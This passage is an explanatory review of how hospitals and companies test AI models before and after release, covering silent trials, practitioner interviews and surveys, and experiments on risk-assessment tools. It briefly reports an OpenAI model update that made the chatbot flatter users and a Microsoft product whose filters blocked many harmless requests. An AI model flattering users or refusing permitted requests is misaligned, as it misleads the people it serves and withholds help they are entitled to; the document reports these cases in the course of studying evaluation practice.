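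Even with enough money, a small hospital would have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a year and sepsis occurs in 7% of them, or 70 stays. If a sepsis model catches a third of those cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 22% to 44%. With more than 2,500 cases, Michigan could narrow the interval to about 31% to 35%. The small hospital would need decades of records to do the same, and by then the model and the patients would have changed.

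Ten hospitals could pool their records and get an interval of about 30% to 37% from a single year. The hospitals would need to be similar, or a good average could hide a hospital where the model fails. A hospital system can pool records more easily than independent hospitals can, since it already has shared management and often a shared records system.

### Silent trials

A hospital can also test a model on new patients without affecting their care. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model makes a prediction for each patient, but the software hides the predictions from doctors and nurses. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients.

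A silent trial can find faults that a test on old records would miss. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* notes that a silent trial reflects the hospital's real mix of patients and its working routines, while past data may not. A silent trial also runs the model inside the hospital's own software, so it could expose the urgency model's problem with missing blood pressures before the problem harmed anyone.

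Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024, and that clinicians never saw the predictions. The researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays, month by month. With about 175 admissions a month, chance alone could shift the measured accuracy by up to 7 percentage points in either direction, so only a large monthly drop would be good evidence that the model was getting worse. Over the full six months, the margin falls to about 3 points.

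The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model ran the first model silently at the same time. The first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second model's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts to care for patients and could not switch them off.

Showing the new model's alerts to staff may have made the model look better than it was. A doctor who sees an alert might order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders. An alert could therefore contribute to a patient being counted as having sepsis, and the alert would then be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

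Silent trials cannot show whether nurses would respond to the model's advice or whether patients would do better as a result. *AI as an intervention* treats them as a step before more expensive studies, such as randomised trials, that can measure the effect on patients. Silent trials also reveal little about rare faults, such as the one with dizzy stroke patients, which are better tested with invented patients. And if the model is good, patients go without its help for as long as the trial lasts.

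### Generative tools, and customers outside hospitals

US hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, most often to write notes from recordings of consultations. The paper describes this as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of 31.5% covered only tools built into the records system. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, nearly double the 2024 rate.

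There is less evidence about whether hospitals test these tools. The 2025 analysis gives no figures on testing, and the 2024 survey gives only indirect evidence. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) examined how hospitals handled their predictive models. Among hospitals that did not consistently test these models for accuracy or bias or monitor them after introducing them, 28% already used generative AI. Among those that consistently did all three, 40% already used it and another 40% planned to within a year.

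*Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that general-purpose models need local tests as much as specialised models do, because patients and clinical needs differ from place to place. A tool that writes notes is in one respect harder to test than one that predicts sepsis. A sepsis prediction eventually turns out to be right or wrong, but a mistake in a note may never be noticed unless somebody compares the note with the recording.

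Even a small hospital could probably spare the 25 hours needed to check 300 random notes at five minutes each. But if staff found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 2,000 notes a year at a hospital that produces 200,000. Doctors would therefore need to keep reading the notes before signing them.

Outside hospitals, most published evidence seems to come from individual customers, such as Harvey and the Ohio emergency call centre. Neither case shows how many law firms or call centres test the models they buy. Banks may do more testing, because their regulators expect them to validate purchased models, but they have little reason to publish the results.

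## Interviews and surveys on why assessment is not routine

Researchers have asked people in industry, mostly at companies that build AI products, what gets in the way of testing models. Deng and colleagues gathered every peer-reviewed study of this kind that they could find up to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched databases and followed citations until they found nothing new, ending with 161. The studies are about "responsible AI", which includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. This is broader than release review, but it covers most of the testing and documentation that a review depends on.

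### What has improved, and what has not

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job until a researcher asked about it. Developers in later studies more often saw them as part of their job already, but they may have worked at more careful companies. The best evidence of a change therefore comes from a researcher who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. The practitioners thought that people in their field had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

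The work has also become more organised. Early interviewees described finding biases by accident or raising them in "water cooler conversations". Many interviewed since 2023 describe set procedures and colleagues who do this work full time, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Practitioners now regularly use free software for measuring fairness, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, whereas many participants in the early studies had never heard of such tools.

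Other things have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that people lacked the training or expertise to do the work well. More than 120 also reported that companies gave it a lower priority than building and launching products, and more than 100 described guidelines and tools as too general for daily use. Companies ask outsiders for help more often than they used to, but usually after the main features are settled. Good specialists are expensive and busy. In every healthcare study in the collection, privacy rules made it hard for developers to show their data to clinicians.

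These totals show how often researchers heard a complaint, not how many companies have the problem. A paper may count the same whether one interviewee in twenty mentioned a shortage of staff or all twenty did. The review also gives inconsistent figures for where participants worked, putting the share of papers that included Americans at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another.

Nearly all the evidence is self-reported, and most of the papers used interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask what they are doing, and even fewer ran controlled experiments. Most of the papers also deal with older predictive models.

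Four newer studies focus on generative AI or on agents. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied teams at Microsoft adding language models to products. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, questioned product managers, who set a product team's priorities and prepare its work for launch. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed people at organisations from tiny start-ups to large corporations. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed AI companies while developing a set of tests for agents.

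| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviewees; 182 people who answered survey questions on language models | Internal channels at Microsoft; emails to 12,878 employees |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees; 303 survey respondents | A large technology company's invitation and personal contacts; a website that pays people to answer surveys |
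| Van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees, February to May 2025 | Professional networks, social media and conferences |
| Lu and colleagues | 27 companies, December 2025 to January 2026 | Invitations to 50 companies linked to one start-up accelerator |

None of these samples is random. Fewer than 3% of the Microsoft employees who got the email replied, and people who agree to spend an hour discussing how they test AI probably care more about testing than their colleagues do.

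### Launch dates and promotions

A product manager whom Smith and colleagues call Jae told them that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". This can discourage testing. Suppose that a thorough test takes three weeks and finds a serious fault in one product out of 20. Over 20 launches, the company accepts 60 weeks of delay to prevent one serious failure, which may be worth it. But 19 of the 20 managers launch three weeks late and have no prevented failure to point to. The other manager prevents a failure that might not have appeared until after they had changed jobs.

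In the survey, 37% of respondents said that a lack of incentives made it harder to use generative AI responsibly, compared with 46% who said they lacked resources or tools. The true share for incentives could be higher, since few people like to admit that they would test more if they were paid for it, or lower, since a lack of rewards from the company is a convenient excuse.

Testers often have no control over the schedule. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, they had to meet deadlines set by product teams, and some said they had time only for superficial checks. Start-ups had the most trouble, because a company that may run out of money in six months is unlikely to spend a month looking for bias. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that testers who report a problem late in development are told, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it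 later." In this interviewee's experience, nobody then pays to fix the problem.

Testing does not always slow a team down. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about how they put models into use. A staged release could take several months, so engineers wanted to discard weak ideas before starting one. A manager working on self-driving cars said that the team had moved more of its checks earlier to go faster. This gives teams a selfish reason to test early, although that reason is probably stronger for faults that reduce a model's accuracy than for harm to people who never use the product.

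Smith and colleagues also found that people who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI, or that their company had principles or a policy on it, were more likely to report each of eight practices, such as auditing a tool or protecting private data. The largest effect was for red teaming at companies with a policy, and they describe a policy as making a practice "up to fourteen times more likely". That figure is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did red teaming, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% did at companies with one, which is less than nine times the share.

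Even the smaller figure doesn't show that writing a policy causes red teaming. The same person reported both, and concern about attacks might lead a company to do both. The result for incentives is more informative. Clear incentives were associated with more audits, bias tests and red teaming, but were not clearly linked to steps such as protecting private data. This may be because a product manager can decide alone not to paste customers' records into a chatbot, but can't postpone a launch for an audit without the agreement of people who may lose money from the delay.

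### Work that everyone leaves to somebody else

Another product manager, called Peter in the study, described the many teams and the bureaucracy between a product and the market. Peter concluded, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Several others, usually at larger companies, also believed another team was responsible for these questions.

Earlier research had found that engineers, designers and ethics specialists saw product managers as the people who made such decisions, but Smith and colleagues found that product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors. If the engineers rely on the product manager, and the product manager relies on a specialist team, each may be acting sensibly given what they believe, yet nobody checks how the urgency model handles a missing blood pressure reading.

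A central review team can make this worse as well as better. When one exists, a product team has reason to think that someone else has looked for problems. But the central team may know only what the product team wrote on a form, as with Microsoft's automatic sorting of projects, and may assume that the product team has already run the obvious tests.

Only 17% of the survey's respondents said they were unclear about what was expected of them or how it related to their role. This figure may understate how much of an obstacle unclear ownership is, because people who wrongly believe that another team has done the checks would have no reason to choose this answer. Interviews are better at finding this mistake because a researcher can ask who the other team is and what it did.

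Ownership of the testing tools can be just as confusing. A Microsoft engineer told Nahar and colleagues that another team owned the system for evaluating the engineer's product. Sometimes the dashboard showed no data for two weeks, and the engineer's team had to find someone who could explain why. About 43% of the survey's respondents reported problems with this kind of infrastructure.

Sharing responsibility can work if there is an established way to do it. Smith and colleagues cite research on German start-ups that successfully implemented ethical practices. These companies treated the work as both an individual and a collective duty, and could draw on a German tradition of making company decisions in groups. Few American product teams have a similar tradition, so making one person responsible for each check is probably simpler for them.

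### Too few people who know how to test

Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies. At 19 of them, developers tested the product as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release. Most of the companies were young and had few employees to spare, but some larger organisations have the same problem. An engineer on a Microsoft team with no data scientist said that when something went wrong, they didn't know what was happening or how to fix it.

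Experience with ordinary software can be misleading. Engineers expect a program to pass all its tests, so they may see 63 failures as 63 things to repair. A colleague at Microsoft explained that 63 failures on a language-model benchmark may just show the model's limits.

Some of the evidence here shows what people do, as well as what they say. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Kaur and others observed data scientists using tools meant to explain a model's behaviour. The data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away behaviour that should have made them suspicious. In another study, participants tried to make a model fair to men and women by deleting the patients' or customers' sex from the data. This often fails because other details reveal a person's sex. For example, a hospital record without a field for sex may still include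 a pregnancy test. Deleting the field also makes it harder to check whether the model makes more mistakes for women.

People who misuse a tool in this way usually think they have used it correctly. They would not report the problem in a survey, and might even answer that they had tested their model for bias. Interviews and surveys therefore probably underestimate how much a lack of expertise matters.

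### No agreed measure of harm

When Smith and colleagues gave people a list of possible difficulties, 77% chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like, far more than chose any other answer. But 27% said they had no difficulties, so at least 4% must have given both answers, which contradict each other, unless one of the percentages is wrong. The question covered any use of generative AI at work, including asking a chatbot for help, and only about half of the respondents had the title of product manager. Some respondents may have been unsure how to use AI responsibly for tasks such as tidying up emails, which does not stop a company from testing its products.

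The interviews are more convincing because they give examples. Jae said many people building AI features did not know what to test, why they should test it or how to think about risk. At Microsoft, teams had "so many arguments" over what counted as a bug. It is harder to agree on whether a summary is misleading or just short than on whether a calculator has given the wrong sum. Nearly half of the respondents to the Microsoft survey said people there tended to choose measures ad hoc.

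Thirteen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble deciding what to measure or what counted as good. One worked on filtering content for a media company. A list of forbidden words that might be suitable elsewhere was useless for a music catalogue, where the lyrics are full of such words and one artist is called Child Abuse. Another tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team had not noticed this and had no measure that would have shown it.

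A release gate needs a pass mark, and people who disagree about what matters may base it on whatever they can all accept measuring. A governance specialist described a meeting at which product managers, designers and engineers were talking about different things. They eventually chose "groundedness", meaning whether the documents supplied by the customer support the chatbot's answer, because people objected to it least. Groundedness is useful, but a chatbot that perfectly repeats a hospital's guidelines can still give dangerous advice if those guidelines are five years out of date.

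A company may be mainly trying to measure something other than harm. In the *AlphaEval* survey, 16 of the 27 companies named unstable or inconsistent output as a main technical challenge, and only four named safety or compliance. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product, and nine relied on people looking through a small set of model examples. The people who build AI can also have different priorities from the people it affects. Deng and colleagues cite a survey in which the American public put more weight on safety and privacy, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness first. A measure that everyone on a product team accepts may therefore miss what the product's customers worry about most.

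### Scores that do not say what to fix

Teams that trust a measure may still not know what to do with its results. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap", and 17 of their 19 interviewees described it. The interviewees worked on products such as medical records software, voice controls for cars and tools for lawyers, usually built on another company's model. Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two of the researchers coded the interviews, after first coding three separately to check that they understood the answers the same way.

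In older machine-learning products, the response to a warning was often obvious. If incoming data no longer resembled the training data, engineers retrained the model. A product built on a language model has more parts that could be at fault. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives a wrong answer about visiting hours. The model may not have used the right document, the search system may have found the wrong one, or the instructions may have required a brief answer. One interviewee said it is very difficult to improve a product that scores 4.6 out of ten without knowing what caused the score.

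Six settings with only two choices each give 64 combinations. The researchers recommend changing one setting at a time and recording the effect, which would take seven rounds of tests, including one of the original version. This is good advice, but it can miss two changes that help only together. Small tests also make it hard to see whether a change has worked. If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 85 of another 100 after someone rewrites its instructions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

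The gap also weakens the case for testing at all. The governance specialist asked what the company would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and the best answer was that it would watch for trends. When the specialist asked whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. This is partly a failure of will, because a company can withdraw a product without knowing which component caused the bad scores. A release gate needs only an agreed limit and someone with the authority to enforce it. The company can find the cause afterwards, although a manager will be more willing to stop a launch if someone can say how long the repair will take.

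The researchers disagree about whether teams should rely less on human judgement. Twelve of the 19 interviewees began with informal "vibe checks", OpenAI's name for its own hands-on testing. Nahar and colleagues treat reliance on human judgement largely as a burden to reduce, and 77% of their respondents reported that testing took manual effort. (The later paper misquotes this as teams spending 77% of their effort on manual testing.) Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such judgement may be a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams use it more systematically.

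One designer building a writing assistant tried different prompts on the same set of fictional characters, read the replies aloud, and recorded a score out of ten for each in a spreadsheet. The scores were subjective, but another person could repeat the exercise and compare the results. A tester who only feels that something is wrong is easy to overrule, as happened before OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users.

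### Tests that go out of date

Companies often change the model inside a product, and each change makes earlier test results less reliable. A team can reuse its test questions, but the new model will give different answers, and somebody has to judge them. One engineer at Microsoft said that after a model change, the team reruns the tests, does more red teaming, gets approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board, and then runs a trial on some of the users. If these steps took three weeks and the model changed four times a year, a team would spend 12 weeks a year rechecking a product it had already approved.

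About 40% of respondents to the Microsoft survey reported problems with moving to a new model. Some teams save time by running their tests automatically on a schedule, which about 30% of respondents had tried. Many also let one language model grade another's answers. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that these evaluations were unreliable, yet only 3% had tried them and not found them useful. Both can be true, since an unreliable grader can still find the worst replies for a person to check. But almost nobody described any technique in the survey as useless, so people may tend to be generous about methods they chose themselves.

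Lu and colleagues asked companies how confident they were, after changing the model or its instructions, that the new version was better. Seven were highly confident, 17 had low confidence, two had none, and one did not yet make frequent updates. The 17 make up 63% of the sample, but the sample is so small that the true figure for similar companies could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Even that range assumes that the companies that replied were typical, and nearly half of those invited did not reply. Lu and colleagues were also promoting a new set of tests, so they had some interest in finding a need for it. Still, a company has little reason to say it can't tell whether its own updates are improvements unless this is true.

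The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 already treated test data as needing constant maintenance. They added failures that users had encountered, made sure important groups of users were well represented, and kept older versions of a model to go back to if a new one failed. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to go back, because the supplier can withdraw the old version.

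### Forms that replace thought

A manager can see in seconds whether a form is complete, but may need days to find out whether the answers are right. When time is short, people therefore put completing the form ahead of getting the answers right. In many of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking for this reason. The evidence is mostly about these fears and does not show how often people filled in forms without thinking.

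Better evidence comes from other fields. Deng and colleagues point to legal research on American employers, who set up new procedures in response to anti-discrimination laws. Courts treated the procedures as evidence that a company had acted properly, even where its treatment of employees had not changed. A release review could likewise be accepted as evidence of proper conduct without changing what a company does, if a regulator asks to see a risk assessment but never asks how the company acted on it.

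People also complain when there is too little documentation or no standard way to do it. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, interviewed 17 people at the Dutch bank ING. They found that widely used descriptions of how to build a machine-learning model left out documentation and risk assessment, that standards were lacking, and that some of the paperwork needed to be automated. Automation would save time, and Meta's software already fills in review forms. But engineers are less likely to notice that an explanation of why a model is safe is weak if they only approve the finished text than if they have to write it themselves.

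Some records help the people who keep them. One of the product managers in the *Guardrails* study described a tool that tracked every request for data, along with the data's source and licence terms. When a security or compliance team had a question, the manager could give them a reference number instead of starting a search. The governance specialist's team recorded why it had chosen each measure so that the next team would not have to start over. Only six of the 19 people in the study described keeping such records, and the specialist said that most people were not used to it.

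### The product teams' case against central review

Product teams have reasonable complaints about central review, most commonly that it is slow. At Microsoft, the Deployment Safety Board must approve any feature that uses a language model before a team can release it. A manager told Nahar and colleagues that so much testing and signing off was bound to affect the release schedule, but accepted the aim of keeping harmful content away from customers. Microsoft's automatic sorting and Meta's automated first review are partly meant to shorten the wait.

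Product teams also find central rules too general. In several recent studies, participants said they could not turn their company's policies into everyday engineering tasks. The makers of the urgency model, which outputs only a number, might have to fill in a standard questionnaire that covers preventing hate speech but not missing blood pressure readings. Standard safeguards can also be too strict. The filters in one Microsoft product blocked so many harmless requests that a user complained online.

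Their third complaint is that central rules can keep a team from seeing how its own product behaves. Microsoft does not let developers read business customers' conversations with its AI products. A researcher there called this a "huge, huge challenge" for anyone trying to find out what was going wrong, but thought the company was right to be so careful. Some teams instead have a language model read the conversations and report only a score.

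Researchers have seldom asked the people who run central reviews to answer these complaints. Deng and colleagues list legal, compliance and procurement staff among the groups that studies have neglected. The nearest thing to a reply comes from van der Maden and colleagues, who spoke to three people whose job is to evaluate or govern AI products. Two of them said that product teams involve them too late. One tries to be present when a team is first planning a product, because the alternative is "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". The other described having to tell a team that its product was not good and that they would have to rebuild it. A reviewer who first sees a product a week before its launch can hardly find a serious fault without delaying it.

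They could also reply, as Meta's former director of responsible innovation argued about privacy, that being close to a product doesn't make someone an expert. The people closest to the urgency model know best how it handles a missing reading, but they also have the most to lose if someone decides it isn't ready.

Each side could be right about different products, and company records could show how often each is. A review system normally records when a team submitted a product, when reviewers asked a question and when the team answered. If most of a six-week review is spent waiting for reviewers, the company needs more reviewers or fewer rules, but hiring reviewers would make little difference if most of the time is spent waiting for the team to run tests it should have run months earlier. None of these interview and survey studies reports such records.

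## Experiments on tools that help teams find risks

Several research groups have made tools to help product teams find risks. The best evidence on whether these tools work comes from the few controlled experiments. Asking people whether they like a tool cannot show that it works, because they may enjoy using it but find no more risks than before.

### A description of the data

A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. The 23 participants, mostly working engineers and students, thought aloud as they spent about 25 minutes planning a face-recognition system. The system was for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". All participants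 received 171 sample photographs, in which 71% of the people appeared to be men and 89% appeared to be white, and 11 participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. An interview followed, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

| When the participant first raised a problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
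| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The rates were 64% (seven of 11) in the datasheet group and 33% (four of 12) in the other group. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. The details make a real effect more believable. Four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. The other three were looking at the photographs or the project description, as were the four from the other group. The one person who never raised a problem had a datasheet but did not open it.

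Boyd made the problems fairly easy to find by stating in the datasheet that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them might not have consented. A supplier might leave that out. Boyd also decided alone which remarks counted, while watching recordings that showed who had a datasheet. Calling face recognition "scary" counted, but giving an example of its misuse without objecting did not. According to Boyd, these borderline remarks did not affect the totals.

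Asking people directly about problems is much simpler and also worked well. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one problem, five of them only when Boyd asked directly. A company could easily add that question to a form. Boyd suspects that people would get used to answering "no", and suggests asking it at irregular intervals.

### Possible harms, shown while people write prompts

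Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built and tested Farsight, a tool that runs beside the window in which someone writes instructions for a language model. It shows a warning symbol, news reports about similar products that went wrong, and possible uses and harms generated by a language model. The full version also has an editable tree diagram that links each use to the people it affects and the harm it might do them. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

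The participants were 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. The control group had an online document that combined Microsoft's four-step method for thinking about harms with a list of 20 kinds of harm. This is a stricter comparison than a blank page would be, because product teams can already get guides like these for free.

Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing, unaided, the possible harms of an email summariser. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a program that detects toxic comments, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide (14 people each). The third exercise, on an article summariser, was again unaided. It is the best part of the design, because people could no longer get answers from Farsight. Finally, 28 of them tried a second tool on a maths tutor, so that the researchers could compare each version of Farsight with the guide when the same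 people used both.

A harm counted only if the participant stated who would suffer and how. For example, an app's users might lose money because a model had written insecure code. Participants using Farsight could include harms the software suggested, but only if they agreed with them and would report them to colleagues and managers.

Between the first and third exercises, the average number of harms that people listed on their own rose by 2.4 for those who had used Farsight and by 3.0 for those who had used Farsight Lite, but fell by 0.1 for those who had used the guide. While using the tools, people with either version of Farsight listed about four more harms than people with the guide. These are large effects, between 1.2 and 1.6 standard deviations.

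Wang and colleagues tested the gains in unaided work by comparing each group with its own earlier score, so the test does not directly show that Farsight beat the guide. Even so, the gap between the groups is wide, though part of it comes from three people who listed fewer harms after using the guide, perhaps because reading it had tired them.

The quality of the extra harms is less clear. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom also wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms for likelihood and severity. Three of them rated each harm, without knowing which tool had been used to find it. They found no significant difference in quality, but their ratings were so inconsistent that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

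Participants disagreed partly about what counts as a harm. Farsight suggested that students who did not use the maths tutor might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others did not accept that a product could harm people who did not use it.

The experiment also had no list of right answers. A team could list ten harms from the hospital's urgency model, including patients' unease at being scored by a computer, and still overlook the missing blood pressure readings. Researchers could avoid this problem by using old products whose failures are now known. They would show participants only what the original team knew before launch, then count how many of the later failures each participant predicted.

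### Drafts of the risk report

Other tools write part of the assessment. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks. In 96% of those, the risk text was copied from other cards. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, retrieves the cards of similar models and records of past incidents, and a language model uses them to draft a ranked list of risks with suggested remedies. When tested against the cards of popular models, it found about 75% of the risks that developers had listed. Only about 20% of its suggestions matched a listed risk, but many of the others may have been valid, since the cards were incomplete.

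In the main experiment, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, and explained their choice in writing. Everyone did this twice with different models, once after reading the risk section of the original model cards and once after reading RiskRAG's reports. Three of the authors counted the risks and remedies in each explanation and scored its reasoning out of five, and their scores agreed closely. With RiskRAG, developers did significantly better on all three measures, and designers named more risks and reasoned better. The media professionals' improvement was not statistically significant.

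People wrote these explanations soon after reading the reports, so the counts may partly measure how much they repeated. The experiment also can't show that anyone chose a better model, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs with no right answer. Developers changed their minds somewhat more often after RiskRAG's reports than after the ordinary cards (82% against 76%). People's confidence fell after both. Rao and colleagues argue that RiskRAG made people more cautious because confidence fell further after its reports, but the difference was not significant.

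In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 practitioners, none of them privacy experts, to use either a written template or the same template with suggestions from a language model. Each person had 40 minutes to name three privacy risks of an imaginary product, such as an assistant that summarises meetings, and to propose remedies. Thirteen independent privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks from the language-model version averaged 5.1 for relevance and 5.5 for severity, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 for the template alone.

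A full point is a substantial gain, roughly the difference between "slightly agree" and "agree". But everyone had to name three risks, so the experiment could not show whether the language model helped people find more. No group worked without a tool, so it is also unclear how much the template helped. The experts may partly have been rating the language model's ideas, which matters if a company wants its staff to learn to find risks themselves, but hardly matters if it only wants a good report.

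Experiments on these tools probably attract people who already care about the subject. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for not accounting for how motivated their volunteers were. Participants also usually work alone, whereas teams do many real assessments. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) found that nobody had compared the existing AI tools with teams brainstorming without AI. For *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks and could revise it after using a new tool. Comparing the drawings before and after cannot by itself separate the tool's effect from the effect of having more time to think. None of these experiments tested software that, like Meta's automated review, decides whether a person needs to look at a release at all.

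### From noticing a risk to reducing it

An engineer who notices a risk may not know what to do about it. Many of Boyd's participants worried about privacy, but only two considered a way to protect it. The participants' ideas for correcting the unbalanced set of photographs ranged from collecting more pictures to darkening the skin of white people in the existing ones.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured bias in what engineers built instead of asking what they had noticed. About 400 people, mostly from a machine-learning course and the rest freelancers, wrote programs to predict 20,000 adults' scores on a mathematics test from details in a job application. One group got unrepresentative training data, and a second got representative data. The other two groups got the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them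 also got a plain-language guide to correcting the flaw in the data.

Better data reduced bias the most, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those given the guide did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. For most participants this was a graded exercise rather than a product launch, but it is still a strong warning against counting awareness of bias as success in itself.

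A tool that helps teams notice faults can lose much of its effect before a product reaches customers. Suppose a company's new products contain 100 serious faults, and a tool raises the number its teams notice by half, from 40 to 60. If teams fix half of what they notice, they fix 30 faults instead of 20. If later tests would have caught five of the additional ten anyway, only five fewer faults reach customers.

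### A trial with real product teams

Deng and colleagues want researchers to test such remedies inside companies' ordinary work. For example, a supplier might have 40 product teams that each make four releases a year. The new step could be to spend an hour with a tool like Farsight at the start of a project, then record what the team did about each risk. No team would do this for the first six months. Ten teams, chosen at random, would then start every six months until all 40 had. After two and a half years, the supplier would have 200 releases made with the step and 200 without.

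Comparing teams within the same six months would avoid crediting the new step with a general improvement, such as a better underlying model. The company should count every release after a team's starting date, even if the team skipped the step, because the teams that skip it are probably the most rushed. People who do not know which teams had started using the step should decide what counts as a serious incident. They should rely mainly on customers' reports and system logs, since teams that have learned to look for harm may also report more of it.

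Serious incidents may be too rare to be the main measure in a company of this size. If 10% of releases normally caused one and the new step halved that, the company would need about 430 releases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the normal rate were 1%, it would need about 4,700 of each. A more practical main measure would be whether independent testers can find a serious fault in the finished product that the team has not dealt with. If they found one in 40% of ordinary releases and 25% of releases with the new step, about 150 of each kind would be enough. The trial's 200 allows a small margin because releases by the same team tend to resemble each other.

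Companies are used to randomised tests, and OpenAI ran one before launching the update that made its chatbot flatter users. Review processes are harder to test this way. A test on a chatbot's millions of users can produce a result in days, but a test on the few dozen teams in a review process needs years, during which the company may reorganise the teams or replace the tool. Competitors would also get much of the benefit of a published result, and a bad result could embarrass the company or hurt it in court.

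Managers may also object to withholding a safety measure from some teams. This objection is strong if the company can introduce the measure everywhere at once and already has good evidence that it works. But if the company only has enough trainers for ten teams at a time, some teams have to wait anyway, and drawing lots for the order has almost no downside.
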